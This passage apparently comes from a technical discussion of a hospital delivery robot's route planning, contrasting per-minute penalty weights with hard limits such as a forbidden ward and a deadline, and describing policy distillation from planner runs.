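This is the staff's ranking, but the weights penalize every minute instead of setting a deadline. If new lifts cut R2 to 7 minutes and R3 to 10, the total penalties become 27 and 30. The robot would still take R2, even though R3 would now be both quieter and on time.

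The designer could express the request better as limits, with one input that marks the ward as forbidden and another that gives the minutes left. A planner would produce trips for many settings of both, and the designer would distil the policy again from those trips. With five minutes left and a trolley in the way, the robot would then have the input it needs to tell whether it can finish a detour in time. If the staff make this request only once or twice a year, running the planner each time takes less work than training a new policy.
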